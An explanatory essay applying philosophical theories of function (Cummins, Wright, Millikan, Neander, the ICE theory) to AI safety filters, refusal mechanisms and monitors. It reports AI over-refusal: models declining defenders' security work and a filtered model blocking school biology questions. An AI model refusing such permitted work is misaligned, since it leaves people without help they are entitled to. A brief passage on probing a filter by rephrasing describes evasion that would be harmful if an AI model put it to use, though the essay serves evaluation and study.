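# The Function of Safety Components in AI Systems: Contribution to the System or Intended Purpose

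## What is a safety component, and what is being asked about its function?

A safety component is a part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that reduces harm, or that someone added to reduce harm. For example, a filter may block dangerous questions before they reach a chatbot, and a monitor may read the commands that an AI agent runs on a computer. Most commercial chatbots also have a trained tendency to decline certain requests. European Union law defines "safety component" more narrowly.

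Reducing harm and being there to reduce harm are different properties, and a part of an AI system can have either without the other. For example, engineers may add a safety filter that blocks only requests the chatbot would have declined anyway, while a formatting rule that nobody thought of as a safeguard may happen to break a common attack. On one account, a part's function is what it contributes to the system around it. On a rival account, its function is what it is for, which depends on what its designers intended or why somebody kept it. Philosophers have debated versions of both accounts since the 1970s, mostly using hearts and kidneys as examples, and the distinctions apply to software with little difficulty.

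### Models, systems and training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks, and a system as one or more models together with other components. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content.

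Developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. The model gains broad information about the world, but this stage isn't designed to make it decline dangerous requests. In safety training, which comes afterwards, developers train the model further on data they choose to make it safer. They may have people rate its answers and reward the kinds that people rate well, or construct attacks and train the model to withstand them. This training changes the weights so that the model declines more of what its developers want it to decline, without anyone writing a rule for this into the program.

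Developers assemble the system only after that, and they can then add parts that were never in the model, such as a filter. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish safeguards "baked into the model parameters" during development from those that monitor and control the model from outside once it is in use.

### Where the three kinds of component sit

A chatbot may run a user's request through a filter before the model receives it. A filter is a separate classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes such as "allow" and "block", and it is often a smaller trained model. Some filters check the model's answer instead, before the user sees it. Anthropic runs filters of this kind around its model Claude Fable 5. An Anthropic help page describes automated checks on every user request, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier fires, the system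 sends the request to another model, Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user may therefore still get an answer to a "blocked" request, but from a model that could give a malicious person less help.

If the filter lets the request through, the model may still decline it. The internal structure that leads it to decline is the refusal mechanism. This mechanism is a pattern in the same weights that produce the model's other outputs, not a separate program that could be opened or uninstalled. Finding the pattern is a research problem. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports that one group traced refusal to a single direction in the model's activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a text), and that later groups found it spread over several directions.

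A monitor is also a separate process, which reads the model's outputs, actions or written reasoning and flags or stops some of them. Bengio and colleagues list monitors that look for signs of malicious use across a user's interactions, so that the developer can close the account, and monitors that read the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that some models write out before they answer. Unlike a filter, which can hold back a message, a monitor may only alert a person, possibly after the event.

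The categories of safety component overlap. Karne uses "monitor" for text classifiers that check incoming requests, which is a filter's job, and also for probes, small classifiers that take the model's own activations as their input. A probe is not part of the model, because an engineer can remove it and the model will behave exactly as before. This is a reasonable test of whether a component is separate. By this test, a refusal mechanism is not separate, because removing it changes the model's behavior.

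A person whose request is refused may not be able to tell which part of the system refused it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models decline requests, therefore counts "service-level refusals", where the provider's interface blocked the request before the model could produce anything, separately from refusals in the model's own voice. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that a model with a filter in front of it has two parts that can refuse, and that published safety scores usually combine their refusals. An evaluator who runs the system can tell the two apart, because the filter replaces the model's answer with a fixed text when it blocks, so each refusal comes from only one of them.

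### Testing a part and testing a system

An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model or system, before or after release. It may measure what the model can do, how easily an attacker can bypass its safeguards, or what effects it has. For safety components, the important choice is what to test.

In a component test, the evaluator tests the part by itself. For a filter, this means running it on prompts that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, then reporting its recall (the share of harmful prompts it catches) and its false positive rate (the share of harmless prompts it flags). Such tests require few resources, are repeatable, and allow fair comparisons between filters, but they leave out the rest of the system. Karne objects that recall counts every catch equally, even though catching a request the model would have refused anyway adds nothing.

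In a system test, the evaluator sends requests through the whole system and judges the final output. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), which proposes a way of organising safety decisions around small language models, reports controlled experiments on single mechanisms, followed by a system test of 600 cases. The system correctly handled 195 of 240 harmful or adversarial requests and 42 of 45 harmless control requests. The controls are needed because a system that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests, though 45 requests are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. These totals don't show how much each component contributed. A system with a useless filter can pass because its model is cautious, and even an excellent filter may not be enough if the model readily complies with harmful requests.

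### Which sense of "function"

The word "function" has two technical senses that are not at issue here. In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. Every classifier computes one, mapping texts to scores. In programming, a function is a named block of code that other code can call, and a filter may well contain one with a name like "check_request".

Neither sense allows us to say that the filter is doing the wrong thing. If a filter assigns the score "dangerous" to a question about table salt, that is part of the mathematical function it computes. The sense at issue here is the one in which the kidney's function is to extract waste from the blood. Garson's *Function and Teleology*, a survey of the philosophical debate, identifies two properties of statements about function in this sense. They are explanatory, because they give roughly the reason the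 thing is there, and normative, because they set a standard for what it is supposed to do, which it can fail to meet.

### The filter and the chemistry homework

Suppose a company builds a filter to block requests for help with chemical weapons, but in practice it mostly blocks chemistry homework. What is the filter's function?

Even a competently built filter can block mostly harmless requests. Suppose a service popular with schools receives 100,000 chemistry questions in a week, ten of them from people who want a weapon. If the filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless questions, it will block nine dangerous requests and about a thousand harmless ones, so over 99% of the blocked requests will be homework questions. A 1% false positive rate is reasonable by the field's standards. Karne sets every monitor to flag 1% of a large pool of ordinary prompts before comparing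 the monitors. Homework questions about toxic gases resemble dangerous requests more than ordinary prompts do, so the real rate could easily be higher.

According to the purpose answer, the filter's function is to block weapons requests. Its designers meant it to do this (its design function), and if the company keeps the filter from year to year because it stops such requests, blocking them is also its selected-effect function. Blocking the pupils is a side effect, even though there are a thousand of them.

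On the contribution answer, we cannot say what the filter's function is until we name a capacity of the system. The filter contributes up to nine blocked requests a week to the system's capacity to withhold help with weapons, and fewer if the model would have declined some of them without it. It contributes a great deal to the system's capacity to keep pupils from getting chemistry answers. Philosophers call what the filter contributes to a named capacity its causal-role function. The filter has one for each capacity it contributes to, so blocking homework is not its "real" function just because that is what it mostly does.

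Something close to this has happened with Fable 5, a very capable model that its developer surrounded with strict filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal response. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collects users' complaints about other school-level biology questions. Screenshots and single tries establish that this occurred, but not how often. According to the product's own notice, the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work.

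That notice complicates a simple version of the purpose answer. Even if the filter's breadth was intentional, blocking the protein question was presumably not part of its purpose. Anthropic foresaw such blocks and accepted them, which is different from aiming at them, and it counts a classifier's flagging of out-of-scope content as an error. An account of purpose must therefore separate what designers aim at from what they accept as a side effect, and outsiders may have little evidence for telling the two apart.

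Designers can make this easier by writing the purpose down. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter whose developers fixed a written specification before generating any training data. Each entry states the harmful behaviour to block and the legitimate contexts to preserve, such as journalism, victim support and high-level education. When a filter with a purpose like that blocks homework, it is failing at one of its two tasks rather than producing a side effect.

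### Three demands on a notion of function

Philosophers commonly want three things from an account of function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) treats them as canonical in the debate about living things, but notes that not everyone accepts them and that they are not strict conditions.

An account of function should distinguish functions from side effects. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not their function. The heart pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound, but only the pumping is its function. This distinction is easy to draw under the purpose answer and harder under the contribution answer. Robert Cummins, the philosopher most associated with the contribution answer, denied that the distinction is objective. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* reports his reply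 that the heart functions as a pump relative to circulation and as a noise maker relative to the capacity for making sounds, and that which capacity deserves an explanation depends on the researcher's interests.

An account of function should also allow for malfunction. A camera that can no longer take pictures counts as broken because taking pictures, which its manufacturer made it to do, is still its function. Cummins rejects this requirement too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view implies that a heart with a hole in it that cannot keep up the circulation lacks the function of doing so. Similarly, a filter that catches nothing after a bad update has stopped being a part that contributes to safety, so it has not malfunctioned. Most engineers will find this odd, and it conflicts with the usual vocabulary of AI safety. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines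 a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. This definition depends on purpose, and the developer's purpose can conflict with that of a user, such as the pupil who intends to get an answer.

Finally, an account of function should explain something, and the two accounts explain different things. The purpose answer explains why a component is there. A manufacturer puts windshield wipers on a car because they remove water, and a system has a filter because filters block weapons requests. For Cummins, a statement of function helps explain how a system does what it does, by describing what its parts do and how they fit together. "Why does this chatbot have a filter?" and "How did this chatbot come to withhold that recipe?" are both good questions, but an answer to one may not help answer the other.

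### What an evaluator has at stake

Scoring a safety component requires some view of what it should do, and the choice of view can change the result. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) provides an example. Campbell and his colleagues at Scale Labs analysed 2,390 real exchanges from a student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender. The models refused 12.2% of them outright, and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing off weak points. They were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload".

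How those refusals should count depends on what is being evaluated. Campbell observes that most safety benchmarks treat refusal as success, so under that scoring each one is a pass. If the purpose of the refusal mechanism is to deny help to attackers and give it to everyone else, each one is a failure. If the evaluator wants to know only how much the mechanism contributes to stopping attackers, these refusals are irrelevant, because no attacker was asking. Campbell writes that safety here "works exactly as designed, yet still fails" the people who defend systems. Whether it works as designed depends on what the designers intended, which we can't learn by counting refusals.

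## What does it mean to define function by contribution to a system?

An evaluator can find out what a filter does for the system around it without knowing what its designers intended. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, based his account of function on this kind of finding. He argued against the view, then common among philosophers, that stating a thing's function explains why it is there.

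Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, two philosophers of science, tried to explain why vertebrates have hearts from the fact that vertebrates need circulation. Cummins objects that other things can circulate blood. Surgeons have put artificial pumps into living bodies, so we can infer from the need for circulation at most that there will be some sort of pump. Similarly, the function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, but the right kidney can normally do this alone, so we cannot infer from clean blood that the person has a left kidney. AI systems often contain the same kind of redundancy, for instance when a filter blocks requests that the model behind it would mostly decline anyway.

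Cummins makes an exception for things that people put in place deliberately. If someone asks why a sundial has an upright piece, "because it casts a shadow that shows the time" is a good answer, since it gives the maker's reason. But suppose the upright is a stone that fell from a ruined building onto an old mosaic, and local people have told the time by it ever since. The stone's function is now to show the time, but that doesn't explain how it got there. In science, on Cummins's view, a statement of function explains how a larger system does what it does.

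### The definition

The analyst first chooses a system and one of its capacities, then breaks that capacity down into simpler capacities of the parts and shows how the parts, working in a certain order, produce it. Cummins uses an assembly line as an example. The line can make its product because each worker can do one task and the tasks happen in the right order. A worker can do many other things, such as whistle or speak French, but his function on the line is the task we cite when we explain how the line makes the product.

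Let *x* be the part, *s* the system, *G* the capacity of the system that we want to explain, and *A* the analysis that explains it. The function of *x* in *s* is to do *F*, relative to *A*, if and only if:

1. *x* is able to do *F* in *s*; and
2. *A* is an appropriate and adequate explanation of how *s* can do *G*, and part of that explanation is that *x* can do *F*.

Neither condition depends on who put the part there or whether *G* is good for anyone. Allen, Bekoff and Lauder, in *Nature's Purposes*, illustrate the definition with a pigeon's wings, which have the function of generating lift relative to the pigeon's capacity for flight. Cummins adds that the wings would keep this function even if flying stopped helping pigeons survive. Similarly, a filter can have the function of blocking a class of requests even if blocking them benefits no one.

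The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a complete explanation of this kind has two stages. The analyst first shows how the capacity could arise from simpler ones, then that the actual system has parts with those simpler capacities. The second stage is easy to forget with software. A company's diagram may show every request passing through a filter even though an engineer has switched the filter off for some customers. The diagram would then correctly explain how a system could decline dangerous requests but misdescribe how the actual system works.

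Some analyses technically satisfy the definition but have little value, and Cummins gives an example. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, the sounds combine into a general circulatory noise, and the heartbeat accounts for the throb in it. Although this is presumably true, he doesn't think it entitles us to say that the heart's function is to make a throbbing sound.

Cummins answers that an analysis is more valuable the less sophisticated the capacities of the parts are than the capacity of the whole, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more complex the organisation that joins the parts. Complexity matters because it takes a complicated arrangement to get from simple parts to a sophisticated whole. Explaining how a machine that stores ones and zeros can solve logic problems meets all three criteria well, while explaining a noise by smaller noises meets them poorly.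 Cummins concedes that this gives only a sliding scale, on which talk of functions makes less and less sense as the organisation gets simpler, a result he says may be disappointing but can't be avoided.

### One filter, two functions

Suppose the company whose filter blocked chemistry homework tries to fix the problem by adding a second classifier that is larger, more careful and slower. The filter no longer blocks anything. It scores each question in a fiftieth of a second. Questions with low scores go straight to the model, and those with high scores go to the second classifier, which takes two seconds to decide whether to block them. The model may still decline to answer any question that reaches it.

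Let *s* be this whole arrangement and let *G* be the capacity to decline dangerous requests. The filter can detect questions that look like requests for weapons. The slow classifier can tell a real request for a weapon from homework that resembles one, and the model can decline some of what the other two let through. Relative to this analysis, the filter's function is to pick out the questions that need a careful look.

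In the same system, *G* could instead be the capacity to answer users quickly. With the numbers from before, about 1,000 of the week's 100,000 questions go to the slow classifier. If every question went there, every user would wait two seconds longer. With the filter in front, the average extra wait is about a twenty-fifth of a second. To explain why the system is quick, we would cite the filter's ability to let ordinary questions skip the slow classifier, so that ability is the filter's function relative to speed.

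The filter only scores texts, but it has two functions because it contributes to two of the system's capacities, answering quickly and declining requests for weapons. A filter that gave every question a low score would make the system slightly faster than the real filter does, but it would contribute nothing to declining requests for weapons. We therefore can't check the claim that "the filter performs its function" until we know which capacity is meant.

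The first of these analyses is only moderately good by the three marks. Its organisation amounts to a few boxes and arrows, and the slow classifier's capacity to recognise requests for weapons is almost as sophisticated as the capacity we set out to explain. We can still learn from it, for example, which requests depend on the model's own caution. But "the system stops dangerous requests because it contains a classifier that recognises dangerous requests" comes close to explaining a capacity by a smaller version of itself. We can improve the analysis by applying the method again inside the classifier and asking which of its parts respond to which features of a text. Researchers can look for such parts by ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part and measuring what changes.

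### Is the account too generous?

Critics object that this account allows almost anything to have a function. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Paul Griffiths, in which a bit of dirt lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. The dirt contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow of liquid, so on this account it seems to have a function, though few people would say it does.

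Software often has effects that nobody intended. Suppose an old bug in a chatbot cuts off any message after a certain length, and the best-known attacks on the chatbot are very long messages. The bug contributes to the system's capacity to resist attack, so it has a function on the contribution account, though not on a purpose account. Counting such accidental contributions as functions is useful here, because an engineer who fixes the bug without knowing what it contributed will make the system less safe.

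The three marks exclude some of the odd cases. The dirt's capacity to obstruct liquid is neither simpler than the pipe's capacity to control the flow nor different in kind from it, so the analysis has little interest. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, critics say it is unclear which systems this restriction covers. Other philosophers have therefore proposed firmer limits. Paul Davies attributes functions only to parts of hierarchically organised systems. Carl Craver requires the part to be a component of a mechanism, roughly a set of parts whose organised activities produce some result.

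Craver's requirement gives us a reason to deny that the dirt has a function, if we think of the dirt as something stuck in the pipe and not as one of the pipe's parts. It is less help with the original filter, which belonged to an organised arrangement of parts whether we look at the weapons requests it stopped or the homework it blocked. We therefore can't use the requirement to show that stopping weapons requests was the filter's function and blocking homework was not.

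Limiting causal-role functions to mechanisms may also bring purpose back into the definition of function. Garson (2021), in *Putting History Back into Mechanisms*, argues that a mechanism always has a proper function, something it is there to do, and that proper functions depend on history. He imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a person that forms by chance. The double's heart pumps blood, but in his view the double has no mechanism for pumping, because it has no past. Most philosophers who write about mechanisms don't think of them as depending on history in this way.

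In *Function Without Purpose*, the philosopher Amundson and the biologist Lauder (1994) defend the account differently, by looking at what biologists do. They note that working scientists choose capacities they consider worth analysing and avoid the "whimsical" functional analyses that critics find easy to invent. Functional anatomists, who study what bones and muscles can do, have long worked this way without first settling what each structure evolved for.

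Some anatomists define function more broadly than Cummins does. Amundson and Lauder describe the work of Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert, who count even a muscle's unused capacities among its functions. An anatomist who takes this view might test how a muscle performs at 40% of its resting length, knowing that in life it never contracts by more than 10%. People who test AI safeguards do something similar when they send a filter strange requests that no ordinary user would write. The difference is that an attacker may some day write such a request.

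Amundson and Lauder also argue that a biologist can measure what a muscle does, but can rarely show which of its effects natural selection favored in the distant past. This argument is weaker for a filter that engineers designed two years ago, since they may have left a specification or may still be available to ask.

Their appeal to practice answers the charge of silliness well, but it leaves the choice of capacities to the judgement of a field. Anatomists have had centuries to develop that judgement, while people who evaluate AI safeguards still disagree about basic cases, such as how to score a refusal to help a network's defender.

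The account is also generous enough to cover harmful contributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it lets us give a functional analysis of how a part contributes to a bad outcome, such as disease or death. Commentators differ over whether this is a virtue, but for safety components it seems to be one. A filter that shows the same message whenever it blocks a request lets an attacker see which wordings got through, and the attacker can rephrase a request until the message stops appearing. The filter thus contributes to the system's capacity to be probed. An evaluator has good reason to record this contribution and should not have to call it an accident first.

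### Whose interests decide?

If the analyst picks the capacity, then a part's function depends on what the analyst cares about. Cummins accepts this. If an assembly line makes several products, a worker's skill may be his function with respect to one product and irrelevant to another. Stirring also has different functions in different recipes, and at different points in the same recipe. It keeps one mixture from sticking to the pot and might mix air into another. The cook can choose the recipe, but that doesn't let the cook decide what effects stirring has.

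The analyst chooses *s* and *G*, but facts about the system then determine a component's function. These facts include whether a filter can pick out weapons requests and whether this ability helps to explain how the system declines them. If the filter gives such requests low scores, then picking them out is not its function relative to the system's capacity to decline them, even if the company wants it to be.

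The analyst's interests also influence the choice of system. Cummins points out that we can speak of the function of a whole organism only if we treat it as part of something larger, such as a hive or a corporation. Suppose we treat the company, rather than its chatbot, as the system. The filter may then contribute to the company's capacity to win contracts with schools, because head teachers ask whether the chatbot has a filter. This is a real causal-role function, and a filter that catches nothing could have it. The claim "Our filter is doing its job" may be true of this function but mislead anyone who thinks it is about the chatbot.

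An evaluator can't use the account to decide which capacity matters. A developer may want to know how the system avoids bad publicity, and a regulator may want to know how it withholds dangerous information. Both can analyze the same filter correctly and assign it different functions. I don't think this makes the ascriptions arbitrary, but measuring the filter better won't settle a disagreement between the two.

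### Can a part be broken?

The problem with malfunction comes from the definition's first condition. As Allen and colleagues observe, the account implies that anything with a function must be able to perform it now. Cummins was content to give up the idea of malfunction, but several philosophers who otherwise follow him want to keep it.

Most of them compare the part with others of its type. Garson quotes versions of this idea from Peter Godfrey-Smith and from Craver in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* (2019). On their view, a heart is malfunctioning if it can't do what other hearts do to keep the blood moving. The same comparison works for software. A company may run a thousand copies of one filter on a thousand servers. If a disk error corrupts one copy and it stops flagging anything, we can call it broken because the other 999 still work.

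Garson objects that the comparison fails when every part of a type breaks at once. If everyone's heart seized up, no heart would fall short of the typical heart, so none would be malfunctioning, which is absurd. Biology has real cases, such as the widespread harm that ultraviolet radiation does to frogs and toads. Such failures are common in software, because companies send the same update to all their servers, and a bad one can break a thousand filters in the same minute.

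The natural fix is to compare today's filters with last month's. Garson points out that the philosopher Christopher Boorse made a similar change to his own theory, which ties function to what is typical of a species. Boorse decided that we must judge what is typical over a period reaching well into the past, longer than "a lifetime or two". But a theory that relies on the past to identify a broken part is a historical theory, and many philosophers had preferred causal-role functions because they seemed to need no history.

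Craver and Valerie Hardcastle also hint at a standard based on what people want from a part. Hardcastle's example is a reflex that makes a baby's chin twitch when someone strokes its palm. The reflex is an accident of wiring, but doctors use it to judge how the brain is developing, so she says its function is to indicate brain development. Garson replies that wanting isn't enough. He would like retractable claws, but the lack of them doesn't mean his hands are malfunctioning. The standard would also have to require that people can reasonably expect the part to do what they want, and he thinks only the usual behaviour of such parts could support that expectation.

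This last step is weaker for artifacts than for hands. A school may reasonably expect a new filter to catch nine in ten weapons requests because the vendor's contract promises it, even if no such filter has ever done so. The contract is also a fact about the past, but it concerns what the vendor agreed to provide rather than what filters usually do.

In *Functions and History*, Conley (2025) argues that Garson has misread the theories he attacks, and that the misreading exposes assumptions about how much a definition of function should explain. A defender can, for example, define the filter's function by what it contributes today and use a separate notion of what is normal to compare that with last month. Only the notion of what is normal then depends on history. This is a fair defense of the definition, but it makes less difference to an evaluator, who still needs some record or standard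 to discover that today's filter is broken.

One can also call a part broken without comparing it with other parts. The first condition requires the filter to be able to do something, but doesn't specify under what circumstances. Suppose the bad update set the threshold for a high score far too high. The filter could still pick out weapons requests if an engineer restored the old threshold, and the system would then decline them again. This distinguishes the broken filter from a spelling checker, which no such adjustment would turn into a safeguard. Somebody still has to decide in which circumstances the filter ought to work without help, because the definition doesn't specify them.

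Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, doubts that scientists can do without such a standard even when they only want to explain how a body or brain operates. She argues that their explanations use a notion of normal, proper function, and that this notion differs from the one Cummins originally defined. If she is right, scientists already rely on the standard during the explanation itself, much earlier than Cummins's defenders suppose.

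A new filter that has never worked is hard to judge by comparison, because it has no other copies, earlier version or normal performance to compare it with. Engineers would still say it is supposed to stop weapons requests, based on what its designers intended. Cummins allows in a footnote that, with a designer's intention in mind, we may properly say a thing's function is to prevent accidents even if it can't do so. He sets this usage aside, partly because brains and organisms have no designers to consult, and partly because what a thing does may differ from what people intend it to do. Complex computers are one of his examples of this difference.

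## What does it mean to define function by what a thing was designed or selected for?

Most philosophers who define function by purpose look for the purpose in the thing's history, as engineers do when they judge a new filter by what its designers intended. That history includes natural selection for a heart, and design, testing and perhaps a decision to keep using it for a filter. Philosophers call these accounts etiological, from the Greek word for cause, because they define a thing's function by what caused it to be there.

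### Wright's two conditions

Larry Wright gave the simplest version in his 1973 paper *Functions*. On his account, the function of *X* is to do *Z* if and only if:

1. *X* is there because it does *Z*; and
2. *Z* is a consequence of *X*'s being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they throb, so only pumping is the heart's function. Wright meant his definition to cover artifacts too. A company has a filter because filters block requests about weapons, and blocking those requests is a consequence of having the filter. Natural selection favored hearts because they pump blood, whereas somebody decided to have the filter because it blocks those requests.

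Christopher Boorse replied in 1976 with cases that meet both of Wright's conditions, although nobody would say they involve a function. In one, a scientist builds a laser that draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose. The hose cracks, and the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The crack leaks gas and is still there because it leaks gas, so Wright's conditions imply that leaking gas is its function. In another case, a man doesn't exercise because he is obese, and he stays obese because he doesn't exercise, so the function of his obesity would be to prevent exercise.

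A software bug can last in the same way. Suppose a bug stops a filter from recording errors, and the company's engineers look for bugs only in the error record. The bug lasts because it keeps the record empty, but that is not what the bug is for. The crack, the obesity and the bug have lasted because of their effects, but no person or process favored them over an alternative for those effects.

Wright's account also has trouble explaining malfunction. A filter that catches nothing doesn't result in any blocked requests, so on a strict reading, blocking them isn't its function. Karen Neander later made this criticism, which resembles the one that critics made of Cummins's account.

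### Copies and the things that make them

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, replaces Wright's loose "because" with a history of copying. Her full definition takes up two chapters of an earlier book, but roughly, a thing has *F* as a proper function if one of these is true:

- It is a copy of earlier things that actually did *F*, and it exists partly because they did.
- It is the product of an earlier device that had *F* as a proper function of its own, and that normally gets *F* done by making things like this one.

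Hearts get their function from being copied, and so does a filter that a vendor copies from last year's because last year's stopped weapons requests. Millikan calls the other kind of function "derived", because a product gets it from whatever produced it. Suppose the vendor keeps a training program because it turns written policies into filters that enforce them. Given a new policy about nerve agents, the program produces a new filter. That filter already has the function of blocking requests under the policy, even though no filter has ever done so.

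This definition makes malfunction easy to explain. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but its function is still to pump because it descends from hearts that pumped. Millikan adds that a producing device sometimes works in abnormal conditions and makes a product that can't do its job. If someone feeds the vendor's program mislabelled examples, the filter it produces may catch nothing from the start, but its function is still to catch requests about nerve agents.

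Millikan accepts Cummins's notion as an account of what a thing functions *as*, which she distinguishes from its function. Clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, though they have no purpose. Similarly, the filter that stopped chemistry pupils functioned as a homework blocker, although blocking homework was not its function.

Her account has the odd consequence that the heart of a chance double, like the one Garson imagines, would have no proper function, because it has no history. Millikan compares it to fool's gold, which has the usual signs of gold but isn't gold. She wants to identify what underlies the cases where people use the word "function", rather than describe how they use it. Chemists did the same for water when they found that it is H₂O. She uses this comparison to answer critics who point out that William Harvey discovered the heart's function two centuries before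 Darwin. Harvey could recognise the function without knowing about natural selection, just as people could recognise water long before they knew any chemistry.

In her view, a thing's present abilities are a sign of its purpose, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid, and in the actual world this sign is always reliable. That claim seems too strong for software. The old bug that happened to cut off long attack messages did something useful in the system, but nobody had put it there or kept it for that reason.

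### What counts as selection

Neander's 1991 account, which concerns living things, defines an organ's function as whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and caused natural selection to favor the genes for that organ. A part malfunctions when it can't do what selection favored it for. Boorse's hose is no longer a problem, because the crack has no ancestors that selection favored for leaking gas. On this account, a useful new mutation has no function in the first animal that carries it, and the chance double's heart has no function either.

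Filters don't have genes, so Neander's definition can't apply to them as it stands. Garson's generalised theory (2017) is wider and defines a thing's function as an effect that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. Differential retention means that some items last longer than others because of what they do, even if nothing copies them. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, describe Garson's example of the developing brain, which grows more connections between nerve cells than it will keep. Connections that tend to fire together survive, and most of the others disappear. A surviving connection leaves no offspring, but it has a function on Garson's theory because the brain kept it and lost others.

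Garson limits the theory to populations because some things outlast others without having functions. Hard rocks outlast soft rocks on a beach, but we wouldn't say their hardness has a function. The rocks aren't a population in his sense because they don't affect one another's chances of lasting.

The retention clause fits the way companies choose software. Suppose a company tries five filters and drops the worst each quarter until two remain. The five compete for the same budget, so they plausibly form a population. If the two survivors lasted because they stopped weapons requests, then stopping weapons requests is their selected-effect function. (Whether the automatic adjustment of a model's weights also counts as selection is a harder question.)

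The company may instead have kept the two surviving filters because schools liked to see them in a brochure, without ever measuring what the filters caught. Their selected-effect function would then be to reassure schools, even though their designers built them to stop weapons requests. To find this out, an evaluator would need the company's records of why it dropped the other three, because the designers' specification gives only the design function.

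Philosophers also disagree about how much history matters. Ostriches descend from birds that flew, so an account that includes distant history might make flight the function of their wings. Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore ties a trait's function to the effects that explain why selection has maintained it recently. This also helps with old software, such as a filter that still contains a rule against a string of characters that used to confuse a model the company has since retired. The rule once had the function of stopping that attack, but if it survives only because nobody has cleaned up the file, then on Godfrey-Smith's account it has lost that function.

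### Does selection come too late?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon make four objections to these theories. Two apply only to loosely worded versions, which count any effect of an inherited trait as a function if earlier instances of the trait had the same effect. Such versions can't separate a trait's proper function from its incidental uses. They also treat traits that do nothing useful as functional. Hearts are reliably red, just as they are reliably good at pumping, so a theory based only on inheritance would have to count their color as functional. Neander's wording avoids this because redness didn't cause selection to favor the genes for hearts.

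The other two objections apply to every version. García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that natural selection does no physical work. It passively filters organisms that must already be pumping blood and staying alive. In their view, the organisms' work, and the benefit it brings, should define function. They also see a vicious regress. Today's heart gets its function from the success of earlier hearts, and if those hearts got theirs from still earlier ones, we never reach the original source of the function.

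The regress seems avoidable because a selection theory requires that earlier hearts pumped blood, not that pumping was already their function. The earliest heart-like organ could have pumped blood without having any function, and its descendants could have acquired the function of pumping because it pumped.

The point about work is stronger. The history of selection doesn't explain how a heart moves blood, and for that we need the kind of analysis Cummins described. The objection also applies to filters, since a filter has to stop some requests before anyone can keep it for stopping them. But the replacement García-Valdecasas and Deacon sketch is hard to extend to software. They identify a function with work an organism does, from moment to moment, to counter its own tendency to break down, and a filter does nothing to keep itself or its server running.

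### Plans in place of ancestors

Many artifacts have a function before they have a track record. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* gives the example of Edison's first light bulb, which already had the function of producing light. If a bulb had this function only because it belonged to a kind that people had kept or copied for producing light, the first bulb wouldn't have had it.

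In *Technical Functions*, Houkes and Vermaas (2010) set four tests for a theory of artifacts. It should give innovative artifacts the functions they intuitively have, separate an artifact's few lasting functions from its passing uses, allow for malfunction, and require some support for the claim that an artifact has a function. Houkes and Vermaas argue that artifacts need a theory of their own, and in *Produced to Use* (2009) they claim that no etiological theory of the time met their requirements.

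Their alternative, the ICE theory, is named after the intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories it borrows from. Its basic notion is the use plan, a series of considered actions that involve handling objects to reach a goal. Putting water in the pot and coffee in the filter is part of a use plan for making coffee. Aspirin has one use plan for relieving pain and another for preventing blood clots, so the same tablet can have two functions.

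On the ICE theory, a person is justified in ascribing to a thing the function of doing *F*, relative to a use plan and a body of evidence, if and only if three conditions hold:

- **I.** The person believes that the thing can do *F*, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because the thing can do *F*.
- **C.** The person can justify these beliefs from the evidence.
- **E.** The person has passed the plan on to others and vouched for these beliefs, or has received the plan together with testimony that its designer holds them.

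The last condition involves a history of communication, but it doesn't require copying or competition. It helps distinguish a car's function from its side effects, because designers tell people to use cars for transport, and no one passes on a plan for using them to make noise.

The evidence can take several forms. De Ridder (2006) explains in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* that a new user may rely on the information on the package, while an engineer may rely on prototype tests and a scientific account of how the thing works. Because evidence is needed, a mad designer can't give a pile of matchsticks the function of flying into space just by intending it to be a spacecraft.

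### A filter on its first day

Suppose a vendor switches on a new filter, the first of its kind, and nobody has yet sent it a dangerous request. The use plan is to place the filter between the users and the model, block every request that scores above a threshold, and have a person review complaints. The designers believe that the filter can detect weapons requests and that the plan will work partly for this reason. In tests, it caught 900 of 1,000 weapons requests that weren't in its training data. The designers have explained all this in the manual.

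The designers can justifiably say at nine o'clock that the filter's function is to block weapons requests. A school that has read the manual can say the same on the designers' word. On Neander's or Garson's account, the filter does not have that function yet, and Garson's account requires it to survive some competition first.

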